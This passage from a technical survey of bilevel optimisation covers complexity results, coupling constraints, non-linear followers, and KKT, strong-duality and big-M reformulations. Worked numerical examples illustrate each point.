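Deng proved in 1998 that the continuous problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of follower variables is fixed. A corner in k dimensions is a point where k constraints meet, so a follower with k variables and m constraints has at most (m choose k) bases, or sets of k constraints that define a corner. The leader can solve one linear program for each basis, and the number of bases is polynomial in m when k is fixed. With 100 constraints, that is at most 161,700 linear programs for 3 variables and up to about 17 trillion for 10, so the method is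 practical only for followers with very few variables. If the follower has only k constraints, at most 2ᵏ sets of them can hold with equality, so 2ᵏ linear programs are enough.

Requiring variables to be whole numbers moves the general problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the follower's problem is then NP-hard itself and an optimal basis no longer proves that a response is optimal. Jeroslow showed this in 1985 for variables that are 0 or 1. Sugishita and Carvalho settled the case of general whole numbers only in July 2026.

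### What coupling constraints add

Henke and colleagues illustrate the effect of a coupling constraint with an example by Kleinert. The follower maximises y. Its constraints limit y to the smaller of 2x and 6 − x, and two others keep x between 3/7 and 39/7. The leader minimises x + 6y subject to 5y ≤ 12.5 + x. Around x = 2 the follower's response is close to 4, which violates the leader's constraint. The leader can therefore choose x only between 3/7 and about 1.39 or between about 2.92 and 39/7. The best decision is x = 3/7, with a value of about 5.57. A descent method that starts in the second interval ends at x = 39/7, with a value of about 8.14.

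If the constraint belonged to the follower, the follower would have to choose 2.9 instead of 4 at x = 2, and x = 2 would become feasible for the leader. Benson proved in 1989 that the feasible set of a linear bilevel program is always connected if there are no coupling constraints. With coupling constraints it can be disconnected, but the complexity does not increase, since the problem is strongly NP-hard without them and in NP with them.

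Henke and colleagues went further and proposed a way to remove coupling constraints without changing the optimal solutions. The follower gets an extra variable e ≥ 0, which must be at least as large as the violation of every coupling constraint. The follower's objective does not depend on e, so in the optimistic version e is as small as possible. The leader no longer has to satisfy the constraints but incurs a penalty of Me, for a large number M. They stated a theorem that some M of reasonable length always works, assuming only that the original problem has an optimal solution.

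Sugishita and Carvalho found a counterexample. The leader minimises x subject to y ≥ 0, and the follower minimises y subject to y ≥ −1 and y ≥ x. The follower responds with the larger of −1 and x, so the leader needs x ≥ 0 and its optimum is x = 0. In the penalised problem the leader can choose x = −1,000,000. The follower responds with y = −1, the violation is 1, and the leader's objective is M − 1,000,000. For any M, the leader can lower this objective without limit by decreasing x, so the penalised problem has no optimal solution. The proof failed because it used constants that were valid for the original problem but not for the penalised one.

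The fix is to also assume that the leader's objective in the penalised problem is bounded below. This always holds when all the original variables have upper and lower bounds, as they usually do in applications. Sugishita and Carvalho also give an explicit size for M, which Henke and colleagues had not been able to do. The original problem must still be feasible. The penalised problem can have a solution even when the original is infeasible, so a user should check that e = 0 in the solution.

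### What NP-hardness rules out

Linear bilevel programming is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it exists if and only if P = NP. Some reviews of bilevel optimisation state that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this.

NP-hardness does not imply exponential running time either. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to support that inference, but it is false. OpenAI refuted it with a 3-SAT algorithm whose running-time bound has an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n), only slightly slower than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation.

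This does not mean that linear bilevel programs now have a faster algorithm. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the new method applies to 3-SAT and its versions with longer clauses, but not to NP problems in general. It doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same obstacle probably applies to linear bilevel programs, since a translation would have to express the arithmetic of the follower's linear program in logical variables. Faster-than-exponential algorithms for all of NP would need a much faster 3-SAT algorithm, one that runs in 2^(n^o(1)) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

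## What does a non-linear leader or follower add to the difficulty?

If the follower has a single response that changes smoothly with the leader's decision, a non-linear leader faces an ordinary non-convex optimisation problem, which may have many local optima but has no difficulty specific to games. A non-linear follower can add more difficulty. It can cause jumps in φ(x), the leader's objective after the follower responds, and even checking a proposed answer can then require finding the global optimum of a non-convex problem.

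### A non-linear leader

Suppose the follower minimises (y − x)². Its only optimal response is y = x, so the leader can replace y with x in its own objective F. If F is y⁴ − 2y² + y/2, which has two local minima, the leader must minimise φ(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x/2. This is as hard as minimising the same function without a follower.

When the response y(x) is unique and smooth, the chain rule gives the slope of φ:

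φ′(x) = ∂F/∂x + y′(x) · ∂F/∂y.

The first term is the direct effect of x on the leader, and the second is its effect through the follower's response. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) explain in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* that a method can use this formula to estimate the slope and move downhill to a stationary point.

Any smooth function can arise as φ, even when the leader's objective is linear and the follower's problem is strongly convex in y. If the follower minimises (y − h(x))² for some smooth function h, and the leader minimises y, then φ(x) = h(x). Finding the global minimum of φ can therefore be NP-hard, as it can for non-convex functions in general. But φ is easy to compute at a given x, so it is easy to tell which of two proposed decisions is better.

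### A follower who hedges

In the finite games solved by linear programs, the follower never needs to randomise because its payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, but a risk-averse follower may need to. In Sinha's *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), the players choose before they know the state of the world, and each values its uncertain payoff X by a risk measure. The main example is entropic utility, −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], which gives more weight to bad outcomes as θ grows.

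Suppose two states are equally likely. One follower action yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. With θ = 1, each action alone is worth about 0.38 to the follower. An even mix of the two yields 1/2 on average in each state and is worth 0.5. The follower therefore strictly prefers to mix, so an algorithm can no longer find its best response by checking each action separately.

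Sinha gives two conditions under which the response is unique and changes continuously with x. The follower's problem is also convex, and in the games that the hardness proof uses, computing φ(x) takes little more than sorting a list. Finding a commitment within a certain fixed distance of the best one is still NP-hard.

The proof encodes the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The leader's mix gives each vertex i a number tᵢ. The follower has two actions for each edge. It plays one with probability roughly proportional to tᵢ − tⱼ when this is positive, and the other likewise for tⱼ − tᵢ. The leader earns most when the follower plays these edge actions, so it wants the sum of |tᵢ − tⱼ| over all edges to be large. Other follower actions penalize the leader for raising any tᵢ above 1. Some best choice for the leader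 then has every tᵢ equal to 0 or 1, which splits the vertices into two groups. With four vertices all joined to each other, t = (1, 1, 0, 0) gives a sum of 4, the most any split can achieve, while four equal numbers give 0.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the constants in the proof cover fixed distances from the optimum only up to about 0.000025, so the result does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.01 of the optimum.

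### Jumps with a convex follower

φ can also jump when the follower's problem is convex, as in Schmidt's example. Chen and colleagues repeat a similar one from a 1987 paper by Lucchetti and co-authors, in which F = x² + y², f = xy and y lies between 0 and 1. The follower chooses y = 0 if x is positive and y = 1 if x is negative, so φ tends to 0 as x approaches 0 from the right and to 1 from the left.

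The follower's response can jump even without limits on y. Suppose the follower may choose any y but incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance from y to the interval between 0 and 1. Its response is then −x/2 for positive x and 1 − x/2 for negative x, which still jumps by 1 at x = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that if the best-response set S(x) is always non-empty, closed and bounded, then φ is continuous for every continuous F exactly when S(x) changes continuously.

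If the follower's objective is strongly convex in y, its response cannot jump in this way. Adding (μ/2)y² to f in the example, with μ > 0, makes the response −x/μ for x between −μ and 0, so it falls continuously from 1 to 0. With μ = 0.1, φ falls steeply but continuously from 1.01 at x = −0.1 to 0 at x = 0. In general, suppose that the follower's objective curves upward in y at a rate of at least μ, that its constraints do not depend on x, and that moving x by one unit changes the objective's slope in y by at most L. The response then moves by at most L/μ per unit change in x, and there is no such bound when μ = 0.

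Chen and colleagues show that a broad family of gradient methods can fail even when the follower's objective is strictly convex and so has a unique optimum. The objective's curvature also has to be bounded away from zero.

### A follower with two valleys

In the next example, the follower's problem is non-convex. The follower minimises f = (y² − 1)² − xy and the leader minimises F = (x − 0.5)² + (y + 1)², both without constraints. F is smallest at x = 0.5 and y = −1.

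At x = 0, the follower's objective has two equally low minima, at y = −1 and y = 1. The term −xy breaks this tie, so the follower's only best response is the right minimum when x > 0 and the left one when x < 0. The minima satisfy 4y³ − 4y = x. For x between about −1.54 and 1.54, this equation has three solutions, the two local minima and a local maximum between them. Near x = 0, the right and left minima are approximately 1 + x/8 and −1 + x/8, so the best response jumps from −1 to 1 as x increases through 0.

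The leader has three cases to compare:

- If x > 0, then y is above 1, so (y + 1)² alone is more than 4.
- If x < 0, then (x − 0.5)² alone is more than 0.25.
- If x = 0, the follower is indifferent between y = −1, which gives F = 0.25, and y = 1, which gives F = 4.25.

The optimistic solution is therefore x = 0 and y = −1, with F = 0.25. The pessimistic version has no solution, because the leader can get arbitrarily close to 0.25 with a slightly negative x but can't reach it.

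A method that looks for a zero gradient will not find this optimum. As x approaches 0 from the left, φ is still falling with slope −1, and then it jumps up by 4. The only stationary point of φ is a local minimum near x = 0.27, where φ is about 4.18, almost 17 times the optimal value. A careful descent from any positive x ends there.

A solver that accepts any local minimum of the follower's problem makes a different mistake. At x = 0.5 the left valley still has a local minimum at y ≈ −0.93, which gives F ≈ 0.005 and looks much better than 0.25. But the right valley is deeper, so the follower's true response is y ≈ 1.06, which gives F ≈ 4.23. The solver has to compare the valleys to find this response. This is easy with one variable, but a function of n variables can have 2ⁿ valleys or more.

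### Which functions can φ be?

φ can behave much worse than this. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that φ can be any lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain, even if F and f are infinitely differentiable and the follower has only three unconstrained variables. Lower semicontinuous means that, wherever the function jumps, its value is no higher than the values it approaches nearby. The domain is the set of x where the function is finite.

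The construction starts from any such function T. The points on or above its graph form a closed set, so by a theorem of Hassler Whitney there is a smooth function h that is zero exactly on that set. The follower minimises h(x, y)², so every y ≥ T(x) is optimal for it. The leader minimises y, and in the optimistic version the follower chooses the smallest of these values, so φ(x) = T(x). The other two follower variables ensure that the follower has no optimal response when x is outside the domain of T.

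T could be continuous but have no slope anywhere, or jump at every rational number. Whitney's theorem only guarantees that h exists, and h may be too complicated to write down. The result rules out any general method that relies on smoothness alone, but it is not evidence that such functions are common in applications.

In the more realistic case where F and f are polynomials, Bolte and colleagues prove that φ can be any semi-algebraic function, meaning one whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Square roots, absolute values and some functions with jumps are semi-algebraic. Requiring the follower's problem to be convex does not help much, as a simplified version of one of their constructions shows.

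Let x be a single number. The follower chooses w between 0 and 1 and any real z, and minimises (1 − xz)² − xw. For fixed x this is the square of a linear expression plus a linear term, so it is convex. The leader uses the product xwz as a switch:

- If x > 0, the follower chooses w = 1 and z = 1/x, so the product is 1.
- If x < 0, it chooses w = 0, so the product is 0.
- If x = 0, it is indifferent, but the product is 0 whatever it chooses.

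If the leader minimises p(x)·xwz + q(x)·(1 − xwz) for two polynomials p and q, then φ equals p(x) for positive x and q(x) otherwise. φ is the same in the pessimistic version, because the tie at x = 0 does not affect the product. With more switches, φ can be any piecewise polynomial function, with any number of pieces and jumps.

The table gives the results of Bolte and colleagues for polynomial F and f in the optimistic version. A box limits each follower variable separately.

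| Follower's objective in y | Follower's constraints | What φ can be |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | Unbounded box | Exactly the semi-algebraic functions |
| Non-convex | Bounded box | Exactly the semi-algebraic functions that are lower semicontinuous and bounded on bounded sets |
| Convex | Unbounded box | At least all piecewise polynomials |
| Convex | Bounded box | At least all lower semicontinuous piecewise polynomials |
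| Convex | Any closed, bounded, convex semi-algebraic set | The same functions as for a non-convex objective on a bounded box |

None of these constructions is possible if the follower's objective is strongly convex. With Whitney's function, the follower is indifferent along a half-line. In the switch, the follower's objective is completely flat at x = 0, and z goes to infinity as x approaches 0. A strongly convex objective has no flat directions, so the follower has only one best response, which changes at a rate of at most L/μ as x changes.

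### Checking an answer

Bolte and colleagues prove that deciding whether the leader can get below a given value is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when F and f are polynomials of degree at most five and every follower variable lies in a bounded interval.

The proof starts from a puzzle about sums. Given a list of positive integers and a range, does the range contain an integer that no selection from the list adds up to? For the list 1, 2, 5 and the range 2 to 5, the answer is yes, because no selection adds up to 4. For the range 5 to 8, the answer is no.

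In the game, the leader chooses a number S from the range by setting its binary digits. The follower chooses a number tᵢ between 0 and 1 for each list entry qᵢ, and minimises

H = Σᵢ (tᵢ(1 − tᵢ))² + (S − Σᵢ tᵢqᵢ)².

H is zero exactly when every tᵢ is 0 or 1 and the selected entries add up to S. The leader's cost is −H. If the leader chooses S = 2, the follower selects the entry 2, so H and the leader's cost are both zero. If the leader chooses S = 4, the follower has to use fractions, such as the entries 1 and 2 and a fifth of 5, for which H is about 0.026. The leader's cost can therefore be negative only if some number in the range is not the sum of any selection of entries. One more follower variable ensures that the leader's digits are 0 or 1, because any other choice adds 1 to the leader's cost.

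Verifying that S = 4 is a good choice requires showing that none of the eight possible selections adds up to 4. With 100 entries there are about 10³⁰ selections, and no short proof is known in general. *Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) notes that recognising an optimal solution is coNP-hard in general, where coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs. It also proves that a related family of problems, in which a decision maker minimises its worst regret under uncertain costs, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard assumptions, these problems therefore have no integer program of reasonable size either.

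The Σ₂ᵖ-hardness proof needs a non-convex follower. Bolte and colleagues do not extend the result to convex followers, because converting the follower's problem into a convex one, as in the last row of the table, may make it too large for the proof to work.

### Whole-number followers

Whole-number requirements are another form of non-convexity, and they make even linear games Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Sugishita and Carvalho show that this remains true when the game has no coupling constraints, every number in the input is −1, 0 or 1, and the players are direct opponents. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem*, a 2026 paper, reports the same hardness for games with uncertain data, even when the players are direct opponents.

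A game with a quadratic follower can be easier than one with a linear follower if the follower's variables need not be whole numbers. Suppose the follower chooses real-valued y to minimise a strictly convex quadratic function with no constraints, and x appears only in the linear part. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations, so the response is linear in x. If the leader's objective and constraints are linear, the game reduces to a single linear program. A linear follower needs constraints to have a solution at all, and those constraints create many corners where the optimum can lie.

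*Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya, 2024) proves that the same game is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, in both the optimistic and the pessimistic version, if y must be a list of whole numbers. The follower still has no other constraints, but terms in its objective can have the same effect. For a single entry y, the expression y² − y is 0 at y = 0 and y = 1 and at least 2 at every other whole number, so a large multiple of it in the objective restricts that entry to 0 or 1. A large multiple of the squared difference between the two sides of an equation enforces the equation in the same way.

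Ignoring the requirement that the follower choose whole numbers gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true optimum of a bilevel program, whereas dropping a requirement in an ordinary minimisation problem gives a lower bound. In an example by Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya, the leader minimises 1000x² + y over whole numbers x, and so chooses x = 0. If the follower minimises (3y − 2)² + xy, its response is 2/3 without the requirement and 1 with it, so ignoring the requirement underestimates the leader's optimum. If the follower minimises (3y − 1)² + xy, the responses are 1/3 and 0, so ignoring it overestimates the optimum.

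The leader can still get a usable decision by solving the game without the whole-number requirement, keeping the resulting x, and then computing the follower's true whole-number response to it. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya prove that the leader's loss from this is at most a constant, which depends on the number of follower variables and on how elongated the level sets of the follower's quadratic objective are. When the leader's problem is linear, the method needs only two or three calls to a solver for NP-complete problems.

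### Non-linear games that stay easy

In a zero-sum game, the follower maximises the same function F(x, y) that the leader minimises. Ties between the follower's best responses don't matter, because they all give the leader the same value, and φ(x) is the largest value of F(x, y) over the follower's options. If F is convex in x for every y, and x does not affect which y are allowed, then φ is convex for the same reason as in a finite zero-sum game. If F is also concave in y, the follower's problem is convex too, so every local optimum of either player's problem is global, however non-linear F is.

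As in linear games, this can fail when x restricts the follower's options. Let F = x² − 2y², which is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, and require the follower to choose y = x. Then φ(x) = −x², and a leader with x between −1 and 1 has a separate minimum at each end. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) proves that such games are NP-hard in general, by a reduction from minimising a non-convex quadratic function over a box.

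*Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) therefore requires φ itself to be convex. In its example, the leader chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise x² + y + 1, and the follower chooses y between −1 and 1 to maximise it, subject to x + y ≤ 0. The follower responds with y = −x, so φ(x) = x² − x + 1, and the leader's best choice is x = 1/2, which gives a value of 3/4. The order of moves matters, because if the follower moved first, it would choose y = 1, which forces x = −1 and gives a value of 3.

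A method for such games must use the slope of φ, which is 2x − 1 in this example. The slope of F in x alone, 2x, leaves out the effect of x on the follower's limit. With a step size of 1, a method that uses 2x alternates between x and −x, and its average is 0, where φ is 1. Goktas and Greenwald give two methods that account for the constraint and reach a value within ε of the optimum in polynomial time. The number of steps grows at a rate between 1/ε and 1/ε³, depending on how strongly the functions curve. They use the methods to compute equilibrium prices in a market model. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) extends the approach to games with many rounds and to settings where only noisy estimates of the slopes are available, and its methods also converge in polynomial time.

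Non-linear terms can also make a game easier. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) studies a finite zero-sum game in which the follower sees the action that the leader has drawn. Each player has a reference distribution over its actions and is penalized for departing from it. The penalty is a positive weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With these penalties, the equilibrium is unique and has an explicit formula. The follower multiplies each reference probability by exp(u/τ), where u is its payoff from that action and τ is the weight on its penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

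For example, let both weights be 1, both reference mixes be even, and the leader choose between A and B. After A, the follower gains 1 from one of its two actions and 0 from the other, and after B it gains 0 from either. The follower answers A with the better action 73% of the time, and the leader plays A 35% of the time. Formenti and colleagues also give an iterative method for these games and prove that, with suitable step sizes, each step shrinks the distance from the equilibrium by at least a constant factor.

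## How is a convex follower's problem turned into constraints on the leader?

The condition y ∈ S(x) requires y to be at least as good for the follower as every other feasible response. If the follower's problem is convex, a few equations and inequalities can replace this condition, because any response that satisfies them is globally optimal. The game then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, called a single-level reformulation, in which a solver chooses x, y and some extra variables together. This reformulation corresponds to the optimistic version of the game.

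### The KKT conditions

Suppose the follower minimises (y − x)² with y between 0 and 1, and the leader minimises (x − 2)² + y² over all real x. The follower's response is x if x lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise the nearer endpoint.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe this response as a balance of forces. The slope of the follower's objective pulls y downhill, and any constraint that y touches pushes back. The multiplier of a constraint is the strength of its push. If α is the multiplier of y ≥ 0 and β that of y ≤ 1, the conditions are:

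- 2(y − x) − α + β = 0, so the forces balance.
- 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0.
- αy = 0 and β(1 − y) = 0, so a constraint that y does not touch exerts no force.

The last two equations are complementarity constraints, and they split the problem into cases:

- If α = β = 0, then y = x, with x between 0 and 1. The leader's cost is (x − 2)² + x², which is lowest at x = 1, with value 2.
- If y = 0 and β = 0, then α = −2x, so x cannot be positive. The best choice is x = 0, with value 4.
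- If y = 1 and α = 0, then β = 2(x − 1), so x is at least 1. The leader's cost is (x − 2)² + 1, which is lowest at x = 2, with value 1.

The remaining combination is impossible because it requires y to be both 0 and 1. The leader therefore chooses x = 2, the follower responds with y = 1, and the leader's cost is 1.

In general, a follower with constraints gᵢ(x, y) ≤ 0 has one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint. The balance condition is ∇ᵧf + Σᵢ λᵢ∇ᵧgᵢ = 0, where ∇ᵧ is the gradient in y. Each product λᵢgᵢ must also be zero, so either λᵢ = 0 or gᵢ = 0. With m constraints this gives up to 2ᵐ cases, and listing them all becomes impractical as m grows.

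### What the follower's problem must satisfy

Salas proves that the reformulation and the game have the same global optima under two assumptions, which must hold for every x the leader can choose. First, the follower's objective and inequality constraints must be convex in y, and any equality constraints must be linear in y. Second, the constraints must satisfy a constraint qualification, which ensures that multipliers exist at the optimum. Linear constraints always satisfy one, and for convex non-linear constraints the usual test is Slater's condition, which requires that some y satisfies all of them strictly.

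One of Salas's examples violates the second assumption. The follower minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0, and the leader minimises (x − 1)² + y². Only y = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the leader should choose x = 1, which gives an objective value of 0. The balance condition is x² + 2μy = 0, where μ is the multiplier. Because y² has zero slope at y = 0, the multiplier term vanishes there and the condition holds only if x = 0. The reformulation therefore returns x = 0, with an objective value of 1. Replacing y² ≤ 0 with the two linear constraints y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 fixes this.

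If the follower's problem is not convex, the KKT conditions admit responses that are not optimal for the follower, because they also hold at local minima and even at local maxima. In the example with two valleys, the reformulation has its optimum at x ≈ 0.49 and y ≈ −0.93, but the follower's true response to that x is in the other valley. The conditions also can't be used when the follower must choose whole numbers. The leader's decisions can be whole numbers, since x is fixed by the time the follower responds.

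### Strong duality

The second reformulation uses multipliers to prove a lower limit on the follower's cost. Remove the follower's constraints, and instead add −αy + β(y − 1) to its cost. For y between 0 and 1 this addition is never positive, so the lowest total over all real y cannot exceed the follower's optimal value v(x). That lowest total is at y = x + (α − β)/2 and equals

(β − α)x − (β − α)²/4 − β.

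At x = 2 with α = 0, this is β − β²/4. Taking β = 1 proves that the follower's cost is at least 0.75, and β = 2 proves that it is at least 1. The response y = 1 costs exactly 1, so it is optimal. Strong duality is the theorem that a convex problem with a constraint qualification always has multipliers that make the limit exact. A feasible y is therefore optimal if and only if some α and β satisfy

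(y − x)² ≤ (β − α)x − (β − α)²/4 − β.

This inequality replaces the balance condition and both complementarity constraints. In a linear game, where the follower minimises q·y subject to Tx + Wy ≥ h, it becomes q·y ≤ (h − Tx)·λ, with λ ≥ 0 and the linear balance condition Wᵀλ = q. The products of x and λ still make the problem non-convex.

The same equation can also remove a product of leader and follower variables. In a pricing game, the leader sets prices x for some goods y₁ to maximise the revenue x·y₁. The customer minimises (x + d₁)·y₁ + d₂·y₂ subject to D₁y₁ + D₂y₂ ≥ b, where y₂ stands for goods from competitors. By strong duality, the customer's total cost equals b·λ, so the revenue is b·λ − d₁·y₁ − d₂·y₂, which is linear, although the complementarity constraints remain.

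### Capping the multipliers

Fortuny-Amat and McCarl showed in 1981 how to write complementarity constraints with yes-or-no variables. In the example, let z be 0 or 1 and require β ≤ Mz and 1 − y ≤ 1 − z, for some large constant M. If z = 0, then β must be 0, and if z = 1, then y must be 1. A second variable does the same for α. This turns a linear game into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

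The constant M also caps the multiplier β, and the answer is wrong if the cap is too low. In the example, β = 2 at the optimum. If M = 1, then β = 2(x − 1) cannot exceed 1, so x cannot exceed 1.5. The solver then returns x = 1.5 and y = 1, with a cost of 1.25 instead of 1.

Here β ends up at its cap, which is a warning, but the solver can also return a wrong answer when neither multiplier is at its cap. If the leader's cost changes to (x − 2)² + 3y and M = 0.2, which keeps x from exceeding 1.1, the solver returns x = y = 0.5, at a cost of 3.75 and with both multipliers at zero. The true optimum is still x = 2 and y = 1, at a cost of 3.

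Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues report in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* that people often use a standard value such as 10⁶ as a bound without justification. Gaps such as 1 − y are usually easy to bound because practical problems have bounded variables. Multipliers are harder to bound because a linear problem with a bounded feasible set has an unbounded set of possible multipliers.

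Checking a given M is also hard. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019), in *There's No Free Lunch*, considered two tests that would guarantee a correct answer in a linear game. Testing whether M exceeds every multiplier at every corner of the multiplier set is coNP-complete. Testing whether M exceeds the follower's optimal multipliers for every x is as hard as solving the game. They concluded that no polynomial-time method could verify or compute a correct M unless P = NP.

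Buchheim pointed out that finding a valid M can be easy even if testing a proposed one is hard, so the claim about computing M does not follow. For a follower with r equations and integer data, he gives q̂(1 + r·r!·Ŵʳ) as a valid upper bound on the multiplier side of each complementarity constraint, where q̂ and Ŵ are the largest cost and constraint coefficients in absolute value. This bound can be computed in polynomial time, but with 20 equations it is about 10²⁶ when q̂ and Ŵ are both 2.

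A constant of that size is useless in ordinary arithmetic because solvers accept a yes-or-no variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵, then z = 10⁻⁵ counts as 0 but still allows a multiplier of 10²¹. Salas takes Buchheim's result to mean that the big-M method is applicable in practice, whereas Ketkov and Prokopyev (2026), in *On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs*, call these constants impractically large. The arithmetic supports the latter view, at least for the general formula. Knowledge of a particular application may give a much smaller valid M.

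Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that it is also coNP-complete to check whether a solution found with a guessed M is optimal, even for direct opponents without coupling constraints. Their proof uses a variant of the construction that forces the leader to take items whole. For each item, the follower maximises 2y subject to 2y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, and the leader requires y = 0. Leaving the item out needs a multiplier of 1 and taking it needs a multiplier of 2, so with M = 1 the solver can only return the empty selection, whatever the items are. Deciding whether this is optimal means ruling out every other selection. For the same reason, the method guarantees no useful approximation when M may be too small.

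### Branching on complementarity

A solver can avoid M by branching on the complementarity constraints directly. It first solves the problem without them. In the first example this gives x = 2 and y = 0, with an objective value of 0 and β = 4. Since neither β nor 1 − y is zero, the solver creates two subproblems, one with β = 0 and one with y = 1. The first has its optimum at x = y = 1, with an objective value of 2, and the second at x = 2 and y = 1, with an objective value of 1. Both satisfy every complementarity constraint, so the search ends and the solver returns the second, which has the lower objective value.

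In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting. It discards any subproblem whose cost is no lower than that of the best solution so far, because further restrictions cannot lower the cost. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still grows exponentially with the number of multiplier-gap pairs. Modern solvers split and discard subproblems automatically if the user declares each multiplier and its gap as a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), a group of variables of which at most one may be non-zero.

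In linear games, the solver starts from a weak relaxation. The balance condition, Wᵀλ = q, contains neither x nor y, so the follower's objective has no influence without the complementarity constraints. In Kleinert's example with a disconnected feasible set, Schmidt gives the first solution as x = 3 and y = 0, with a value of 3, while the true optimum is about 5.57. Strong duality can restore part of the objective's influence through the condition q·y ≤ (h − Tx)·λ. This condition contains products of x and λ, but replacing Tx with a lower bound gives a weaker linear inequality that the solver can add at the start.

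Solvers tighten bounds automatically, but applying the same tightening to the game itself can introduce an error. In another of Schmidt's examples, the leader minimises x subject to x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.5x + 1. The follower minimises y subject to y ≥ 2x − 2 and y ≥ 0.5. The optimum is x = y = 2. The leader's constraints imply that y is at least 1, but raising the follower's bound from 0.5 to 1 changes the solution. The follower then responds to x = 0 with y = 1, which satisfies the leader's constraints, so the optimum moves to x = 0. The follower ignores the leader's constraints, so they can't be used to simplify the follower's problem.

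### Sizes and times

The largest linear games solved by 1992 had 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 follower constraints, according to the survey by Kleinert and colleagues. The survey also describes a 2020 study by Kleinert and Schmidt, whose methods solved 1,051 of 1,077 linear games with up to several thousand variables and constraints, each within an hour. With the inequality from strong duality, SOS1 branching was about as fast as the big-M method and avoided the risk of a wrong constant. For large instances, a penalty method that looks only for stationary points often finds a feasible point in a fraction of a second. Such a point gives an upper bound on the optimal cost but doesn't prove optimality.

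The same scheme works when the follower has a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints, because the balance condition is then linear, as in the first example. Every subproblem is convex if the leader's problem is convex without the follower's condition. Bard and Moore tested this kind of branching in 1990 on games where the leader's problem is linear and the follower's is convex quadratic.

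Non-linear constraints are harder, even when they are convex. The constraint y² ≤ x adds 2λy to the balance condition, and this product makes the subproblems non-convex. Pujara and Sinha note that the balance condition can cause non-convexity even when both players' problems are convex. Solvers such as Gurobi can still find a global optimum if the only non-linear terms are products of two variables. They replace each product with linear upper and lower limits, split the range of a variable to tighten these limits, and repeat. This is slower than branching on complementarity alone because a range can need many splits.

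If each leader variable x is 0 or 1, the products xλ in the strong-duality reformulation are easy to remove. A new variable u equals xλ exactly when 0 ≤ u ≤ λ, u ≤ Mx and u ≥ λ − M(1 − x). In 2019 Zare and co-authors found that this reformulation is faster than the KKT version when the follower has many constraints. But it needs the same kind of cap M on the multipliers, and Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that checking the answer afterwards is coNP-complete here too.

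### Why general non-linear solvers struggle

Another approach is to give the KKT reformulation to a general non-linear solver, which uses gradients to search for a local optimum. These solvers rely on a constraint qualification for the whole reformulation, as well as the one for the follower's problem. But complementarity constraints violate the standard constraint qualifications at every feasible point.

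Let a be a multiplier and b the slack in its constraint, with a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. The feasible points form two edges that meet at a corner. The Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification requires a direction that moves strictly inside all the inequalities. At a point with a = 0 and b > 0, such a direction must increase a, but that violates ab = 0, so the qualification fails.

Relaxation methods replace ab = 0 with ab ≤ t and solve a series of problems with smaller and smaller t. Penalty methods drop the constraint and add ab, with a growing weight, to the objective the leader minimizes. These problems are easier to solve, but their solutions can converge to a poor point.

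The second version of the example, in which the leader's cost is (x − 2)² + 3y, shows how. As x increases from 0, φ(x) falls to 3.75 at x = 0.5, rises to a peak of 4 at x = 1, and falls again to 3 at x = 2. At the peak, β and 1 − y are both zero. Raising 1 − y moves x to the left, raising β moves it to the right, and both lower the leader's cost at the same rate. For small t, the relaxed problem has a stationary point where β and 1 − y are both close to √t, and this point approaches x = 1 as t shrinks. A method that is guaranteed only to find a stationary point of each relaxed problem may therefore converge to a local maximum of φ.

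Researchers distinguish several grades of stationarity for such corners. At an S-stationary point, neither move lowers the leader's cost to first order. At an M-stationary point, one move may lower it if the other leaves it unchanged. At a C-stationary point, both moves may lower it, as they do at the peak at x = 1. A guarantee of convergence to a stationary point of the KKT reformulation is therefore strongest for S-stationarity and weakest for C-stationarity.

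### Local optima that the game does not have

Even a true local optimum of the reformulation may not be a local optimum of the game. For this reason, Dempe and Dutta (2012) answered no to the question in their title, *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program with complementarity constraints?*, even when the follower's problem is convex. Global optima of the two problems do correspond under the assumptions above.

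An exercise by Salas illustrates the problem. The leader minimises (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The follower maximises y subject to y ≤ 1 − x and y ≤ 1 + x, so its best response is y = 1 − |x|. The leader's objective then becomes 2x² − 2x + 1, which has a single minimum at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.

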